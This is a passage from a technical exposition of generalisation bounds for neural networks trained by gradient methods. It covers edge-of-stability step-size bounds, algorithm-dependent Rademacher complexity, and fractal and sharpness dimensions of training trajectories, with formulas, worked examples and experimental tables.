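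One consequence is that GD can't memorise noise at an ordinary step size. Suppose the inputs are evenly spaced and the labels are pure noise. Neighbouring inputs are about $1/n$ apart but their labels differ by about $\sigma$, so a perfect fit has slopes of order $\sigma n$ and changes direction at more than half of the $n$ points. Its slope therefore changes by a total of order $\sigma n^2$. Qiao and colleagues prove that GD can converge to such a fit only if the step size is of order $1/n^2$, however many units the network has.

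The generalisation bound covers only an interval on which $g$ is very likely to exceed a positive constant, such as the middle two-thirds of the range when the inputs are evenly spread. On that interval, every function that GD can settle at has a total slope change below a limit that depends on $\eta$ but not on the particular sample. So although the set of weights GD can settle at depends on the data, the functions they compute on the interval all lie in a class fixed beforehand. The logarithm of this class's covering number grows like $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$, so the one-resolution bound is of order $\varepsilon + \varepsilon^{-1/4}n^{-1/2}$. The best choice of $\varepsilon$ bounds the gap at order $n^{-2/5}$, or about 0.025 for 10,000 examples before constants and logarithms. The bound also scales roughly as $\eta^{-1/5}$, so a step size ten times larger lowers it by a factor of up to 1.6.

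Qiao and colleagues also bound the distance between the learned function and the true function on the sampled inputs, as long as GD fits the noisy labels at least as well as the true function does. They do not prove that GD meets this condition, although it did in their experiments. The error falls as $n^{-4/5}$, the best possible rate for functions with limited slope change, whereas kernel methods can do no better than $n^{-2/3}$. Very large steps make the class too small to contain a good approximation of the true function, and the experiments show the usual U-shaped curve of error against step size.

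### More than one input

With more inputs, the weakly constrained region near the edge of the data becomes much larger. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to networks with $p$ inputs and data spread evenly over a ball of radius 1. The condition again limits a weighted sum of the units' sizes. The weight for a unit whose activation boundary lies at distance $t$ from the centre is about $(1-t)^{p+2}$, which is almost zero near the surface for large $p$.

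They prove that the largest gap over all functions allowed by the step size falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/(2p+2)}$, up to logarithms, and that no estimate of the population risk can be uniformly accurate at a rate better than $n^{-2/(p+1)}$. With ten inputs ($p = 10$), halving the upper bound takes about four million times as many examples, and halving the lower bound takes about 45 times as many. For networks trained with weight decay, the gap falls as $n^{-1/4}$ for any number of inputs, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples.

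Flat minima can overfit, as experiments by Liang and colleagues show. They trained a network of 2,048 units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9, the curvature hovered around $2/\eta$, as the theory assumes. The units kept large weights, but the loss surface stayed flat because each unit was active on no more than about 10 per cent of the data. The network's mean squared error against the true function was 1.1, about the same as the noise variance, so it had fitted the noise. A run with a step size of 0.01 and weight decay had an error of 0.055.

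How bad this gets depends on where the data lie. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) considers inputs drawn from a mixture of $m$-dimensional balls inside a space of many more dimensions. The bound on the gap then falls as $n^{-1/(2m+4)}$, with an exponent that depends only on $m$. Because the whole class has an infinite covering number, the proof uses covers only in the region of points where every half-space through the point contains a reasonable share of the data. It bounds the error elsewhere by the probability that an input lands there.

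Inputs on the surface of a sphere are the worst case. For any $n$ distinct inputs on the unit sphere and any labels of size at most $D$, a network with at most $n$ units fits every label while its largest curvature is at most $1+(D^2+2)/n$. Each example can have its own unit, because a plane can separate any one point on a sphere from the rest. With 10,000 examples and $D=1$, the curvature bound is 1.0003, so the network satisfies the $2/\eta$ condition for every step size up to about 1.99. The condition therefore still allows networks to memorise arbitrary labels, which is what made class-level bounds vacuous in the random-label experiments.

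In experiments by Liang and colleagues with 50 inputs and noise of variance 1, GD on points from a sphere ended with a mean squared error of 1.02 against the true function, while GD on points from 20 lines ended with 0.07. A bound based on the step size therefore has to depend on the input distribution too. It covers only runs whose curvature stays at or below $2/\eta$, and the curvature can exceed that during training.

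### Swapping points between two samples

So far, each smaller class has come from a separate analysis of one training setting. Sachs and colleagues give a construction that works for any algorithm. Draw two independent samples of size $n$, $S^-$ and $S^+$. For each list of signs $\sigma$, form a mixed sample $S_\sigma$ that takes its $i$-th example from $S^+$ if $\sigma_i=+1$ and from $S^-$ if $\sigma_i=-1$. Train on every mixed sample, with the random seed fixed, and collect the results:

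$$\hat W = \{A(S_\sigma) : \sigma\in\{-1,+1\}^n\}.$$

The algorithm-dependent Rademacher complexity is the Rademacher complexity of the losses of the models in $\hat W$, measured on $S^+$. The expected generalisation gap is at most twice the average of this complexity.

The proof leaves out the step at which the algorithm disappeared from the classical argument. It starts from the gap of the trained model, with no supremum. Train on $S_\sigma$ and use the leftover examples as the ghost sample. The expected gap is then the average over both samples and all signs of

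$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\big(\ell(A(S_\sigma),z_i^+) - \ell(A(S_\sigma),z_i^-)\big).$$

This isn't yet a Rademacher complexity, because the trained model $A(S_\sigma)$ changes with the signs. The proof then replaces $A(S_\sigma)$ with the worst model in $\hat W$. This set contains the trained models for every list of signs, so it doesn't change with the signs. Splitting the sum into its two halves, as in the classical proof, gives the factor of 2.

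An algorithm that always returns the same model has a complexity of 0. Seldin's memorising learner has a complexity of 1/4 if it guesses "even" for every student it hasn't seen and the university is so large that no student appears twice. To match the signs, the worst model in $\hat W$ is trained on exactly those students in $S^+$ whose sign is minus. It makes no errors on them and is wrong on about half of the others, which gives the 1/4. Twice this is 1/2, which is exactly the learner's true gap.

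The construction also avoids the problem in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, because $\hat W$ contains only models trained on mixtures of two independent samples, and the negated copy of the training sample is never one of those mixtures.

The high-probability bound is weaker. Replacing one example can completely change the output of an unstable algorithm, so McDiarmid's inequality doesn't apply. Sachs and colleagues instead use four times the maximum of the complexity over all pairs of samples.

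Since $\hat W$ has at most $2^n$ members, its box-counting dimension is 0. Sachs and colleagues therefore use a version of dimension for finite sets. Let $\Delta$ be the diameter of the set and $\nabla$ the largest distance from any point to its nearest neighbour. Let $T$ be the smallest number of subsets that cover the set if each has at least two points and a diameter of at most $\nabla$. The finite dimension is $\ln T/\ln(\Delta/\nabla)$. Eleven evenly spaced points on a line have $T=6$ and $\Delta/\nabla=10$, so their dimension is 0.78. For 1,001 points it is 0.90, and it approaches 1 as the points fill the line. If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the weights and varies by at most $b$, the complexity is at most

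$$L\nabla + b\sqrt{\frac{\dim(\hat W)\,\ln(\Delta/\nabla)}{n}}.$$

Substituting the definition turns the numerator into $\ln T$, so this is the one-resolution covering bound with the resolution set at $\nabla$. One outlying model makes $\nabla$ large and can ruin the bound, though adding artificial points to the set fixes this. Earlier bounds for algorithm-dependent sets needed an extra term, which can be infinite, for the statistical dependence between the set and the sample, but this bound does not.

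For SGD, the step size enters through forgetting. Suppose the loss is $\alpha$-strongly convex and $\beta$-smooth, and all weights lie in a set of diameter at most $D$. Each step with $\eta<2/\beta$ then brings any two weight vectors closer by a factor of at least $\gamma=\sqrt{1-2\alpha\eta+\alpha\beta\eta^2}$, if both use the same example. After $m$ common steps they are within $\gamma^mD$ of each other, whatever happened before. Each of the last $m$ steps uses one of two possible examples, so $2^m$ balls of radius $\gamma^mD$ cover $\hat W$. Choosing $m$ to make this radius at most $1/(2n)$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

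$$R(\hat w)-\hat R_S(\hat w) \le 4b\sqrt{\frac{m\ln2}{n}} + b\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2L}{n}, \qquad m=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(2Dn)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}\right\rceil.$$

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. Take $\alpha=\beta=1$, as in the Gaussian-mean loss, so that $\gamma=1-\eta$. With $b=D=L=1$, 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.18 for a step size of 0.5, 0.38 for 0.1 and a vacuous 1.10 for 0.01. Smaller steps make it worse because early examples then affect SGD for longer. The stability bound for convex losses instead improves with smaller steps, since it grows with the sum of the step sizes. Both are upper limits, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that a bound's dependence on the step size can come from the proof rather than from SGD. Sachs and colleagues also concede that stability gives a better result once SGD is close to the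 minimum. In this example, the exact minimiser has a gap of at most 0.008.

*Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2019) had earlier measured Rademacher complexity over classes that depend on the data, with bounds that cover a whole set of models for each sample. The sets are stable if, after one example changes, every model in the old set has a counterpart in the new one with nearly the same loss. The theorem includes the classical Rademacher bound and the uniform stability bound as special cases. If each set contains only the trained model, the class consists of the models trained on every possible choice of $n$ examples from the combined $2n$, whereas Sachs and colleagues include only the choices that take one example from each pair. In the SGD example with a step size of 0.1, the larger class raises the first term from 0.32 to about 0.98.

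*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) combines a stability parameter for the random set with a Rademacher term in one bound. An adjustable parameter moves this bound between one based only on stability and the classical result for a fixed class. The bound limits the largest generalisation gap over the set, so it suits the weights an optimiser visits during a run.

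### Complexity of a single update

An optimiser can also have a complexity of its own, separate from the models it returns. Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, hold the current weights fixed and consider the set $U$ of updates that an optimiser could make from the next batch. Let $\xi_i$ be the difference between the gradient on example $i$ and the true average gradient. For a batch of $b$ examples, their directional complexity is

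$$\mathbb E\,\sup_{u\in U}\Big|\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^b\sigma_i\,\xi_i\cdot u\Big|.$$

By the usual symmetrisation, twice this value bounds the expected largest error of the batch gradient along any available update. If the curvature is also bounded, this guarantees a decrease in the population loss after one step. SGD and Adam have different sets $U$ even when they start from the same weights and receive the same batch, so the measure can differ between them.

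The theorem concerns progress in one step, not the generalisation gap of the trained model. Its guarantee for population loss requires a fresh batch. When the optimiser draws batches from a fixed dataset, the theorem applies to the training loss and does not rule out overfitting. The complexity also depends on scale, since doubling every update and halving the step size doubles it without changing training. In Rana and colleagues' regression experiments, lower directional complexity went with lower loss, but changing the scaling factors reversed which of SGD and Adam did better.

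## The fractal dimension of the training trajectory

Any class that contains a ball in weight space, however small, has dimension $d$. An optimiser's trajectory late in training is a much thinner set of weight vectors. Since 2020 researchers have tried to replace $d$ in the covering bound with the dimension of that set.

The algorithm now returns a set rather than a single model. It maps the sample $S$ and the random seed to a set $W_S$ of weight vectors, usually those it visits late in training. The quantity to bound is the largest gap on that set,

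$$\sup_{w\in W_S}\big(R(w)-\hat R_S(w)\big).$$

This is the ordinary generalisation gap if $W_S$ contains only the trained model, and the classical worst-case gap if $W_S$ is the same for every sample. Between these two cases, the step size and batch size change $W_S$, so they can change the bound.

### Step size and dimension with a single weight

Camuto, Deligiannidis and colleagues (2021), in *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, run SGD on one weight and two examples, whose losses are $w^2/2$ and $w^2/2-w$. The gradients are $w$ and $w-1$, so a step on one randomly chosen example is either

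$$w \to (1-\eta)w \qquad\text{or}\qquad w \to (1-\eta)w+\eta.$$

With $\eta=2/3$, the first map shrinks the interval from 0 to 1 onto its left third, and the second shrinks it onto its right third. Repeating the two maps forever leaves the Cantor set, which has dimension 0.63. For any step size above 1/2, the two images do not overlap and the dimension is $\ln2/\ln(1/(1-\eta))$. For smaller steps they overlap, the run can come arbitrarily close to every point of the interval, and the dimension is 1. The table also gives the standard deviation of the weight around the minimum at 1/2 once the run has settled.

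| Step size | Dimension of the visited set | Standard deviation of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.035 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 2/3 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Larger steps lower the dimension even though they move the weight farther from the minimum, because the dimension of a set does not depend on how widely it spreads. The dimension of a norm ball was likewise independent of its radius. Full-batch GD with any of these step sizes converges to the single point 1/2, which has dimension 0.

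### The first theorems and their assumptions

Şimşekli and colleagues opened this line of work in 2020 by modelling SGD as a random process in continuous time with heavy-tailed noise, in which very large jumps are fairly common. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, list the assumptions. The run starts at zero, the loss is bounded and Lipschitz in the weights, and the trajectory is bounded and regular enough for its Hausdorff and box-counting dimensions to agree. Leaving out constants, the largest gap on the trajectory is then at most of order

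$$\sqrt{\frac{\dim W_S + I + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $I$ measures how strongly the trajectory depends on the sample.

Camuto and colleagues object that the continuous model is guaranteed to approximate SGD well only for unrealistically small steps, and that the bound does not show how the dimension depends on the step size. They analyse the discrete steps directly. Each batch defines a map from old weights to new weights, and SGD applies a randomly chosen map at every step, as in the example. They assume that the maps contract on average, meaning that the expected logarithm of the largest factor by which a step can stretch distances is negative. The distribution of the weights then converges to a unique stationary distribution $\mu$ from any starting point.

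Their theorem concerns a model drawn at random from $\mu$, not the worst model in a set. For sufficiently large $n$, its gap is at most

$$8\nu\sqrt{\frac{\dim\mu\,\ln^2(nL^2)+\ln(13M/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Here $\dim\mu$ is the smallest Hausdorff dimension of any set to which $\mu$ gives probability 1, $\nu$ describes the spread of the loss, and $M$ limits the dependence between the training errors and the shape of the distribution.

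If SGD picks one of $m$ batches with equal probability and the loss is smooth enough, then

$$\dim\mu \;\le\; \frac{\ln m}{-\,\mathbb{E}\,\ln\|I-\eta H\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the spectral norm and $H$ is the Hessian of the loss on a random batch at a random point of $\mu$. This is the formula that puts the algorithm into the bound, since it contains the step size, the number of batches and the curvature. In the one-weight example it gives $\ln2/\ln(1/(1-\eta))$, which is exact at $\eta=2/3$. At $\eta=0.01$ it gives 69, although a set of single numbers cannot have a dimension above 1.

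For least squares with a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2/2$ and a small enough step, the upper limit on the dimension becomes $\ln m/\ln(1/(1-\eta\lambda))$. With 500 batches, $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, it is about 618 for any number of weights. That is small compared with a million weights, but the dimension must be much smaller for the theorem to be useful. With 50,000 examples and $\nu=L=1$, the first term of the theorem's bound alone exceeds 1 once the dimension passes 7.

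When the batch contains the whole sample, $m=1$ and the dimension is 0. Camuto and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee good generalisation, because the algorithm becomes deterministic and $M$ can grow without limit. In their experiments on convolutional and fully connected networks, the reciprocal of the contraction term rose with the generalisation error. In a regression task, the reciprocal fell as the step size grew, as the theory predicts, but they found no clear relation in classifiers trained on cross-entropy.

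### Estimating a dimension from 5,000 iterates

A training run visits finitely many weight vectors, and a finite set has box-counting dimension 0 because its covering number never exceeds the number of points, while $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ grows without bound as the ball radius $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Researchers therefore treat the recorded weights as a sample from a larger set that an endless run would fill.

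In 2021, Birdal and colleagues proposed a way to estimate that set's dimension using persistent homology, which tracks how a cloud of points joins into connected pieces as points farther and farther apart are linked. The distances at which pieces merge are the edge lengths of the minimal spanning tree, the shortest network of straight links that connects all the points. Let $E_\alpha$ be the sum of the edge lengths, each raised to the power $\alpha$. The persistent homology dimension is the smallest $\alpha$ above which $E_\alpha$ stays below a fixed limit for every finite subset of the set. This dimension equals the upper box-counting dimension for every bounded set, so they could drop the regularity condition from 2020, though they kept the Lipschitz condition.

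The estimate comes from how fast $E_1$, the total length of the tree, grows with the number of points. Evenly spaced points on a line segment give a tree as long as the segment, so the growth exponent is 0. A square grid of $N$ points in the unit square has about $N$ links of length $1/\sqrt N$, so the total grows like $N^{1/2}$. For a set of dimension $D$, the exponent is $(D-1)/D$. To estimate $D$, one takes subsets of the iterates of increasing size, plots the logarithm of the tree length against the logarithm of the number of points, and fits a line. If the line has slope $s$, the estimate is $1/(1-s)$.

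Dupuis and colleagues use the same method with their loss-based distance, the average absolute difference between two models' losses on the training examples. They train with SGD until it gets close to a minimum, then run 5,000 more steps and take the weight vectors from those steps as the trajectory. For classifiers they have to use cross-entropy, because zero-one losses on $n$ examples take only finitely many values and would give dimension 0 for any trajectory. Computing the distances requires the loss of every recorded model on the training set, but a random 40 per cent of the examples gave almost the same estimate.

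Tan and colleagues checked whether the choice of 5,000 steps matters by continuing some runs for 15,000 steps and estimating the dimension in three windows. The Euclidean estimates changed by less than 1 per cent on average between windows, and the loss-based ones by up to about 7 per cent. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, however, the rank correlation across seeds between the loss-based estimates in the first and last windows was only 0.14.

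### Paying for a set that depends on the sample

For 5,000 weight vectors chosen before seeing the data, the finite-class bound limits the generalisation gaps to 0.011 with 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$. The iterates of a training run are harder to bound because they depend on the sample on which we then measure them, not because there are too many of them.

Most trajectory bounds handle this with the total mutual information between the sample and the set. Let $S'$ be a fresh sample, independent of the run. Then

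$$I_\infty(S,W_S) = \ln\,\sup_A \frac{P\big((S,W_S)\in A\big)}{P\big((S',W_S)\in A\big)},$$

where $A$ ranges over all events. Any event that would have probability $p$ if the set were independent of the sample has probability at most $e^{I_\infty}p$ in reality. Take $A$ to be the event that some model in a set of $K$ has a gap of at least $\varepsilon$. For an independent sample its probability is at most $Ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Multiplying by $e^{I_\infty}$, setting the result equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

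$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln K + I_\infty + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With the 5,000 iterates, a mutual information of 1,000 raises the bound from 0.011 to 0.10, and one of 100,000 raises it to 1.

The size of this term in practice is unknown, but it can be large. Suppose that each example takes one of $k$ equally likely values and that the trajectory determines the whole sample, including its order. Then $I_\infty=n\ln k$, so the bound is at least $\sqrt{(\ln k)/2}$ for every sample size, which exceeds 1 when $k\ge 8$. For continuous data the term can be infinite. In the Gaussian-mean example, GD's weights equal $c_t\bar z$, a multiple of the sample mean. This equality holds with probability 1 for the training sample and probability 0 for a fresh one, so the ratio is infinite from the first step.

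GD in that example also converges to a single point, so its limiting set has dimension 0, yet the expected gap is 0.1. In a bound made of a dimension term and a mutual-information term, the mutual-information term must account for the whole gap, so a low dimension alone is not enough to explain good generalisation.

Dupuis and colleagues face a further problem, because their distance compares models only on the training examples. Two models that are close in this sense may have very different population risks. They cut the trajectory into about $\sqrt n$ slices, each containing models whose population risks differ by at most roughly $b/\sqrt n$, where $b$ is the largest possible loss, and cover every slice separately. A model and the nearest centre in its own slice then have similar risks on both the sample and the population. With probability at least $1-\delta-\gamma$, and for small enough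 $\varepsilon$, the largest gap on the trajectory is at most

$$\frac{b}{\sqrt n-1}+\varepsilon+b\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\Big((\dim_S W_S+\tau)\ln\frac{2}{\varepsilon}+\ln\frac{\sqrt n}{\delta}+I\Big)}.$$

The loss only needs to be continuous and bounded, but $I$ is now the largest total mutual information between the sample and the covers of the slices. This is harder to interpret because the sample affects both the trajectory and the distance.

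If removing one example from the distance changes the covers by at most order $n^{-\alpha}$, the bound can again use the simpler term $I_\infty(S,W_S)$. The rate then slows to $n^{-\alpha/3}$, with $\alpha$ below 3/2. This is $n^{-1/3}$ at $\alpha=1$ and close to $n^{-1/2}$ at $\alpha=1.4$, but in the second case the theorem applies only with at least 65,536 examples.

### Stability in place of mutual information

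Andreeva and colleagues argued in 2024 that a dimension is the wrong summary of an optimiser that moves in discrete steps, because the finite set of points it visits has no useful dimension. They replaced it with two quantities that are informative for finite sets. The first, $E_\alpha$, is the sum of powers of spanning-tree edge lengths. The second, positive magnitude, is roughly the number of points that look distinct at a chosen scale. Their bounds still contained a mutual-information term.

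*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* removes it. The assumption, called random set stability, compares two runs that share a random seed but differ in $J$ training examples. For every model that one might pick from the first trajectory, the second must contain a counterpart whose loss on any example differs by at most $\beta J$ on average over the seed. The proof divides the sample into groups of $J$ examples and replaces one group with fresh data. The new trajectory is independent of the group that left, so the random-sign argument works on that group, and stability limits the cost of the replacement. The result is

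$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{w\in W_S}\big(R(w)-\hat R_S(w)\big)\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Rad}_J(W_S)\big]+2J\beta,$$

where $\mathrm{Rad}_J$ is the Rademacher complexity on $J$ fresh examples.

Larger groups reduce the complexity, which falls like $1/\sqrt J$, and raise the stability cost. The two balance at $J=\beta^{-2/3}$, where both are of order $\beta^{1/3}$. For a loss that is bounded by $b$ and $L$-Lipschitz on the trajectory, the expected largest gap is then at most

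$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac bn+\varepsilon L+\beta^{1/3}\Big(1+b\sqrt{4\dim W_S\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}\Big)\Big]$$

for small enough $\varepsilon$. If $\beta=1/n$ and $b=1$, with 50,000 examples and $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$, the last term is about 0.41 for a trajectory of dimension 2 and passes 1 at dimension 14. A similar bound holds with $E_\alpha$ or positive magnitude in place of the dimension.

It is hard to prove that $\beta$ is small. The available argument adds up the instability of every iterate. For SGD on a smooth convex loss with $L=1$, the sum over the first $T$ steps is about $\eta T^2/n$. With 5,000 steps of size 0.01 and 50,000 examples, the sum is about 5, which makes the bound vacuous.

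The measured values are much better. The paper's experiments used Adam for 500 steps to fine-tune a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 images and GraphSAGE, a network for graph data, on a graph version of MNIST. The researchers estimated $\beta$ by retraining with 50 examples replaced, and bounded the complexity by applying Massart's lemma to the number of iterates. The rows below are for a batch size of 64.

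| Network | Learning rate | Estimated $\beta$ | Largest measured gap | Estimated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | $10^{-4}$ | 0.00047 | 0.102 | 1.04 |
| Vision transformer | $10^{-5}$ | 0.00022 | 0.072 | 0.68 |
| GraphSAGE | $10^{-4}$ | 0.00026 | 0.055 | 0.76 |
| GraphSAGE | $10^{-5}$ | 0.00006 | 0.046 | 0.48 |

The bounds are about ten to fourteen times the gaps, and they fall when the learning rate falls. They are only estimates, because $\beta$ is defined over every possible example but the experiment checked only 500 held-out ones. If anything, the estimate of $\beta$ is too low. The theorem also bounds only the average over samples and seeds. The bounds don't use any geometric quantity, because Massart's lemma needs only the number of iterates.

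### Testing the dimension against the learning rate

Dupuis and colleagues trained networks on a grid of six learning rates and six batch sizes and found that the generalisation gap tended to be larger when the dimension was higher. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.93 when the dimension was computed with the loss-based distance and 0.86 with the Euclidean distance. Tan and colleagues repeated the grid with the same datasets and architectures, using part of the original code. The table gives their rank correlations with the generalisation gap. The fully connected networks (FC) have five or seven layers, and the housing task is to predict Californian house prices.

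| Network and data | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Norm of the final weights | Learning rate divided by batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-5, housing | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| FC-7, housing | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| FC-5, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| FC-7, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

The loss-based dimension failed on AlexNet, because several runs with high learning rates had a small generalisation gap and a very large dimension. Tan and colleagues could not explain why these runs appeared in their experiments but not in the earlier ones. The runs had all reached 100 per cent training accuracy. The AlexNet results rest on one seed.

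The last column matters more for the theory. In the classification tasks, the ratio of learning rate to batch size predicted the gap better than either dimension did, and an engineer knows this ratio before training starts. The learning rate sets the spacing of the iterates, so it can change the dimension directly. It may also change the gap separately, in which case the dimension and the gap would be correlated without either affecting the other.

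To examine this, Tan and colleagues fixed the batch size, removed the part of the dimension and the generalisation gap that the learning rate predicts, and correlated what remained. For the five-layer network on MNIST, the correlation for the Euclidean dimension was 0.63 at a batch size of 32 but between −0.08 and 0.22 at the five larger sizes. For the seven-layer network on housing, the correlation for the loss-based dimension was −0.82 at a batch size of 200, the opposite sign to the one the theory predicts. They also tested whether the dimension and the gap remain statistically dependent once the learning rate is known. On MNIST, 20 of 24 tests found no significant dependence, and on housing 20 of 24 did. A non-significant result does not prove independence, but the MNIST correlations give little support to a direct link.

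Tan and colleagues found a clearer failure when they changed the starting point. They first trained networks to fit random labels, then trained them on the true labels. This adversarial initialisation leads to models that generalise poorly. The five-layer network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 both ended with lower dimensions than networks trained from an ordinary start, despite having larger generalisation gaps. AlexNet behaved as the theory suggests.

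Tan and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 at many widths and saw double descent, in which test accuracy rises with width, falls and then rises again. The generalisation gap changed steadily over the same widths, but neither dimension tracked it. The Euclidean dimension instead followed the double descent in test accuracy.

These results do not contradict any theorem, and neither did the audit of the norm-based measures. Tan and colleagues suggest that the runs may violate technical assumptions, or that the mutual-information term may dominate the bound and hide the effect of the dimension. Nobody has measured that term, so the second explanation remains open.

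### The edge of stability

The contraction assumption of Camuto and colleagues fails in ordinary deep learning. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2021 that when GD trains a network with a fixed step size $\eta$, the largest Hessian eigenvalue often oscillates around $2/\eta$, frequently exceeding it, while the training loss continues to fall. This regime is called the edge of stability. GD does not diverge as it would on a quadratic loss, because the curvature of a network's loss changes as the weights move, which can keep them in a bounded region.

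*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) extends the trajectory bounds to this regime by replacing the stationary distribution with the random pullback attractor. This attractor is defined for one fixed infinite sequence of batches. It is the set of places where the weights can be now if they started anywhere in a bounded region at a time far in the past and were updated with those batches up to the present. In the one-weight example it is a single point, because every step at $\eta=2/3$ divides the distance between two runs by 3. The Cantor set is the set of these points over all batch sequences.

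The attractor can be larger when steps stretch some directions. The paper illustrates this with a bumpy loss in two dimensions, whose curvature at the centre is well above $2/\eta$. About 600,000 starting points, all run for 250 steps with the same random noise, collapsed onto thin filaments.

### The sharpness dimension

Near a point $w$, one step of GD multiplies small displacements by the matrix $I-\eta H(w)$. Let $\sigma_1(w)\ge\dots\ge\sigma_d(w)$ be the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its principal directions. Tuci and colleagues define

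$$\lambda_k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{w}\,\ln\sigma_k(w)\Big],$$

where the supremum runs over the attractor and the average over batch sequences. A positive $\lambda_k$ means stretching and a negative one means shrinking. Let $j$ be the largest number for which $\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_j\ge0$. The sharpness dimension is

$$\dim_{\mathrm{SD}}=j+\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_j}{|\lambda_{j+1}|}.$$

It is 0 if $\lambda_1$ is negative and $d$ if $j=d$.

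The formula comes from counting covering balls. After $T$ steps, a small ball of radius $r$ has become approximately an ellipsoid with half-axes $re^{T\lambda_1},\,re^{T\lambda_2}$ and so on. We cover the ellipsoid with balls whose radius is the half-axis numbered $j+1$. Each longer axis $i$ multiplies the number of balls by about $e^{T(\lambda_i-\lambda_{j+1})}$, and the axes beyond $j$ add only a constant factor, so the logarithm of the total is about $T(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_j-j\lambda_{j+1})$. The logarithm of the inverse radius grows like $T|\lambda_{j+1}|$. Dividing the first logarithm by the second gives the sharpness dimension. The full proof also controls how the stretching varies from point to point, and shows that the sharpness dimension is at least the upper box-counting dimension of the attractor.

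Suppose a loss function of three weights has Hessian eigenvalues 22, 5 and 1. Gradient descent with $\eta=0.1$ would diverge if the loss were quadratic, so the logarithms below represent averages over a bounded attractor.

| Eigenvalue | Factor at $\eta=0.1$ | Logarithm | Factor at $\eta=0.05$ | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.2 | 0.182 | 0.1 | −2.303 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.75 | −0.288 |
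| 1 | 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.95 | −0.051 |

At $\eta=0.1$, the logarithms in decreasing order are 0.182, −0.105 and −0.693. The first two sum to 0.077 and all three to −0.616, so $j=2$ and the dimension is $2+0.077/0.693$, or about 2.11. At $\eta=0.05$, every direction shrinks and the dimension is 0. Larger steps raise the dimension here but lower it in the formula of Camuto and colleagues, which applies only while the maps contract.

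Flat directions can greatly increase the sharpness dimension. A direction with zero curvature has factor 1 and logarithm 0. Adding 1,000 such directions to the example raises the dimension from 2.11 to 1,002.11 at $\eta=0.1$ and from 0 to 1,000 at $\eta=0.05$. Tuci and colleagues report that much of the Hessian spectrum of the language model GPT-2 lies near zero. Slightly negative eigenvalues count as stretching, so the sharpness dimension of a large network can be a large fraction of the number of its weights.

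For a loss that is $L$-Lipschitz and lies between 0 and $b$, the theorem limits the largest gap on the attractor, with probability at least $1-\delta-\gamma$, to

$$2L\varepsilon+2b\sqrt{\frac{4\dim_{\mathrm{SD}}\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n}}+\frac{I_\infty+\ln(1/\delta)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{Cb^2}{\sqrt n}$$

for small enough $\varepsilon$ and an unspecified constant $C$. With 50,000 examples, $b=1$ and $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$, the dimension term alone passes 1 at a dimension of about 580. The mutual information between the sample and the attractor remains, and here it has to be small compared with $\sqrt n$, which is 224, to be harmless. A second version uses set stability to remove it, at the cost of the slower rate $\beta^{1/3}$ and a guarantee only on average.

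The theorem implies that the dimension is strictly below $d$, but this follows directly from the assumption that the $\lambda_k$ have a negative sum. It doesn't show that the dimension is far below $d$. The proof also requires the update map to have two continuous derivatives, which rules out ReLU networks.

### Experiments with the sharpness dimension

Tuci and colleagues measure the Hessian at weights near the end of training instead of searching the whole attractor for the supremum. Their smallest test was a three-layer ReLU network on MNIST with 12,960 weights, for which they could compute every Hessian eigenvalue. Over a grid of five learning rates and five batch sizes, the sharpness dimension had the highest correlation with the generalisation gap. The persistent homology dimensions did not follow the gap, and $\lambda_1$ alone had a weak negative correlation with it.

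For a five-layer network with 278,800 weights, they estimated the Hessian's spectrum by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, which avoids storing the full matrix. The sharpness dimension again did best across the whole grid. When they varied the learning rate or the batch size alone and averaged the correlations, the persistent homology dimension of the last 5,000 training steps did slightly better.

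They also studied grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data. They trained small networks on addition modulo 97 using 40 per cent of all possible pairs. In one run with a three-layer network, the sharpness dimension rose while test accuracy improved slowly, dropped sharply when accuracy jumped, and rose again afterwards. The other measures fell steadily throughout.

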